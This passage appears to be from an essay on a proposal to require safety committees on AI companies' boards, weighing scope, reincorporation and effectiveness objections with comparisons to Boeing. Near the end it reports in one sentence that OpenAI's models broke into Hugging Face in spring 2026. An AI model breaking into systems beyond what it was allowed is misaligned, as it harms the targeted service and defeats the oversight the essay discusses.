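Fan and Nguyen want to amend corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies' unusual structures were full of conflicts. They also asked whether founders who write grand public purposes into a company's structure may neglect ordinary good governance. A compulsory committee would give these companies one familiar arrangement in place of each founder's own design.

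The proposed statute would make oversight depend less on companies' goodwill. Anthropic has a committee because it chose to have one, and OpenAI's is currently protected by an agreement with two attorneys general. Another developer could choose not to have one. Under the statute, shareholders would also not have to argue over whether a board had tried to monitor safety, because failing to have a committee would itself break the law.

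Such a law could include the terms of Boeing's settlement, which required a committee dedicated to safety, regular reports to that committee, and directors with relevant expertise. Fan and Nguyen's committee would need all of these and advance notice of launches. Otherwise, it could satisfy the law by meeting twice a year to hear a presentation.

A rule for startups would miss Google and Meta, which build some of the most widely used models. It would also burden a five-person company that makes scheduling software, unless lawmakers tied it to the computing power or abilities of the models. SB 53 already identifies the largest developers by computing power and revenue, so careful drafting could resolve most of this objection.

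Companies could escape a Delaware requirement by reincorporating in another state. A federal law would prevent that, as would a state law that applied to every developer doing business in the state, but either would take much more political effort than amending one state's corporate code.

Some lawyers would object that corporate law is the wrong tool, because it mainly governs relations between a company and its shareholders, and the people most at risk from a bad release are outside that relationship. If the public needs protection, lawmakers could regulate releases directly, as they regulate new medicines. This is a strong argument against relying on a committee alone. But a regulator would still want someone senior inside the company to be responsible for safety, and the regulator and the committee could work together.

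The most serious doubt is whether a committee prevents harm. OpenAI had one throughout the spring of 2026, and its models still broke into Hugging Face. Boeing's new committee met repeatedly before the panel came off. Either company might have done worse without a committee, so these cases do not prove that committees are ineffective. But Boeing's safety meetings helped its directors defeat the second lawsuit, and a compulsory committee could do more to protect an AI company's directors than to protect the public.
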